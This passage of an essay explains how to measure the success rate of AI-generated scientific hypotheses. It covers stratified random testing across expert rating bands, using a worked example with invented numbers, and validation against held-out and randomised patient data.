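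Five tests are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Across many more drugs of the same kind, it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The result also has no baseline. Co-Scientist chose from about 2,300 approved drugs, some of which would presumably harm leukaemia cells in a dish. Testing a few picked at random would show how three out of five compares with chance.

Laboratories have good reason to test only the hypotheses they find most promising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to pay for an expensive test unless they expect it to yield something. The pressure to be selective seems to be growing. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, describes a survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.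 The survey didn't examine the quality of those hypotheses. Because testing is selective, the published record is mostly a collection of examples. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the path from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal".

### Testing a random sample from each rating band

To measure a hit rate, a laboratory has to test some hypotheses that experts didn't like. Suppose an assistant proposes 200 drugs for a disease (the numbers are invented). Experts rate how likely each one is to work, and the team sorts the drugs into three bands. It then draws ten at random from each band and tests all 30 in the same way:

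| Experts' rating | Drugs proposed | Tested | Worked | Success rate | Estimated number that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Middle | 80 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 16 |
| Low | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 |

Eight of the 30 tests succeeded, or 27%, but that overstates the hit rate because the team tested half of the high band and only a tenth of the low one. Each band should count in proportion to its size:

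$$\text{hit rate} = \sum_{b} \frac{N_b}{N} \times \frac{h_b}{n_b} = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of drugs proposed in a band, $N$ is the total, $n_b$ is the number tested and $h_b$ is the number that worked.

A team that tested only the high band would have reported a success rate of 50%, almost three times the estimate for all three bands. It would also have missed that about 26 of the 36 drugs that work are in the other two bands. The ratings in this example are still useful, because a test in the high band is five times as likely to succeed as one in the low band. If the three success rates had been about equal, the laboratory could have done without the experts' ratings.

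With only thirty tests, the overall hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%, and the difference between five successes in ten and one in ten isn't statistically significant. To detect a real difference of that size reliably, the team would need 20 to 25 tests in each band. That many tests would be impossible for clinical trials, but realistic for drugs that a laboratory can screen on cells in a few days.

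The team should define success before it starts, or it could call a result like KIRA6's either a success or a failure. The people running the tests shouldn't know which band a drug came from. The sample could also include drugs that scientists proposed and some picked at random from the full list, which would provide the baselines that the leukaemia study lacked. The leukaemia team could have made a simpler comparison at much lower cost by testing five random drugs from the 25 that the oncologists rejected. That would have given a first indication of whether the oncologists' choices helped.

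Google DeepMind is already paying independent scientists to test hypotheses that they develop with Co-Scientist. It could ask each scientist to also test a few randomly chosen hypotheses and to publish every result, including failures.

However, hit rate shouldn't become the only target, because an assistant can raise it by proposing things that almost everyone already believes. Nearly half of the researchers in the survey that Gamble describes said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work. Teams could report hit rates separately for hypotheses that experts consider familiar and those they consider new, since a 5% success rate may be excellent for bold hypotheses but terrible for obvious ones.

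### Testing hypotheses on existing data

Some hypotheses can be tested without a new experiment, using data that the assistant hasn't seen. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had domain experts evaluate an open-source assistant in four medical case studies. In one, the assistant proposed hypotheses from a dataset on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the team checked them in a separate group of patients. The team also included a randomised negative control, in which any apparent finding should be due to chance.

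Comparison with randomised data addresses part of the baseline problem. If 12 of an assistant's 20 hypotheses passed the check on real data and nine of 20 passed on randomised data, the 12 successes would be much less impressive. The preprint's abstract reports that the system's hypotheses held up in the second group of patients and that the system could distinguish real signals from the randomised controls. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in November 2026, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, makes the more modest claim that the signal was weaker in the randomised controls.

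The later version adds a fifth case, in which the system's analysis of protein data agreed with an independent human analysis. The team fixed the plan for the comparison in advance and ran it blind. This agreement is good evidence that the system analysed the data competently, but both analyses could rest on the same mistaken assumption.

Since these checks take little work once the data exist, a team could run them on every hypothesis an assistant proposes, including the ones experts rated poorly. They work best for hypotheses about patterns, such as which patients live longer. If patients with a certain protein in their blood die sooner in two separate groups, the pattern is probably real, but the protein may be a result of severe disease rather than its cause. Finding out whether a drug that blocks the protein would help still takes an experiment.
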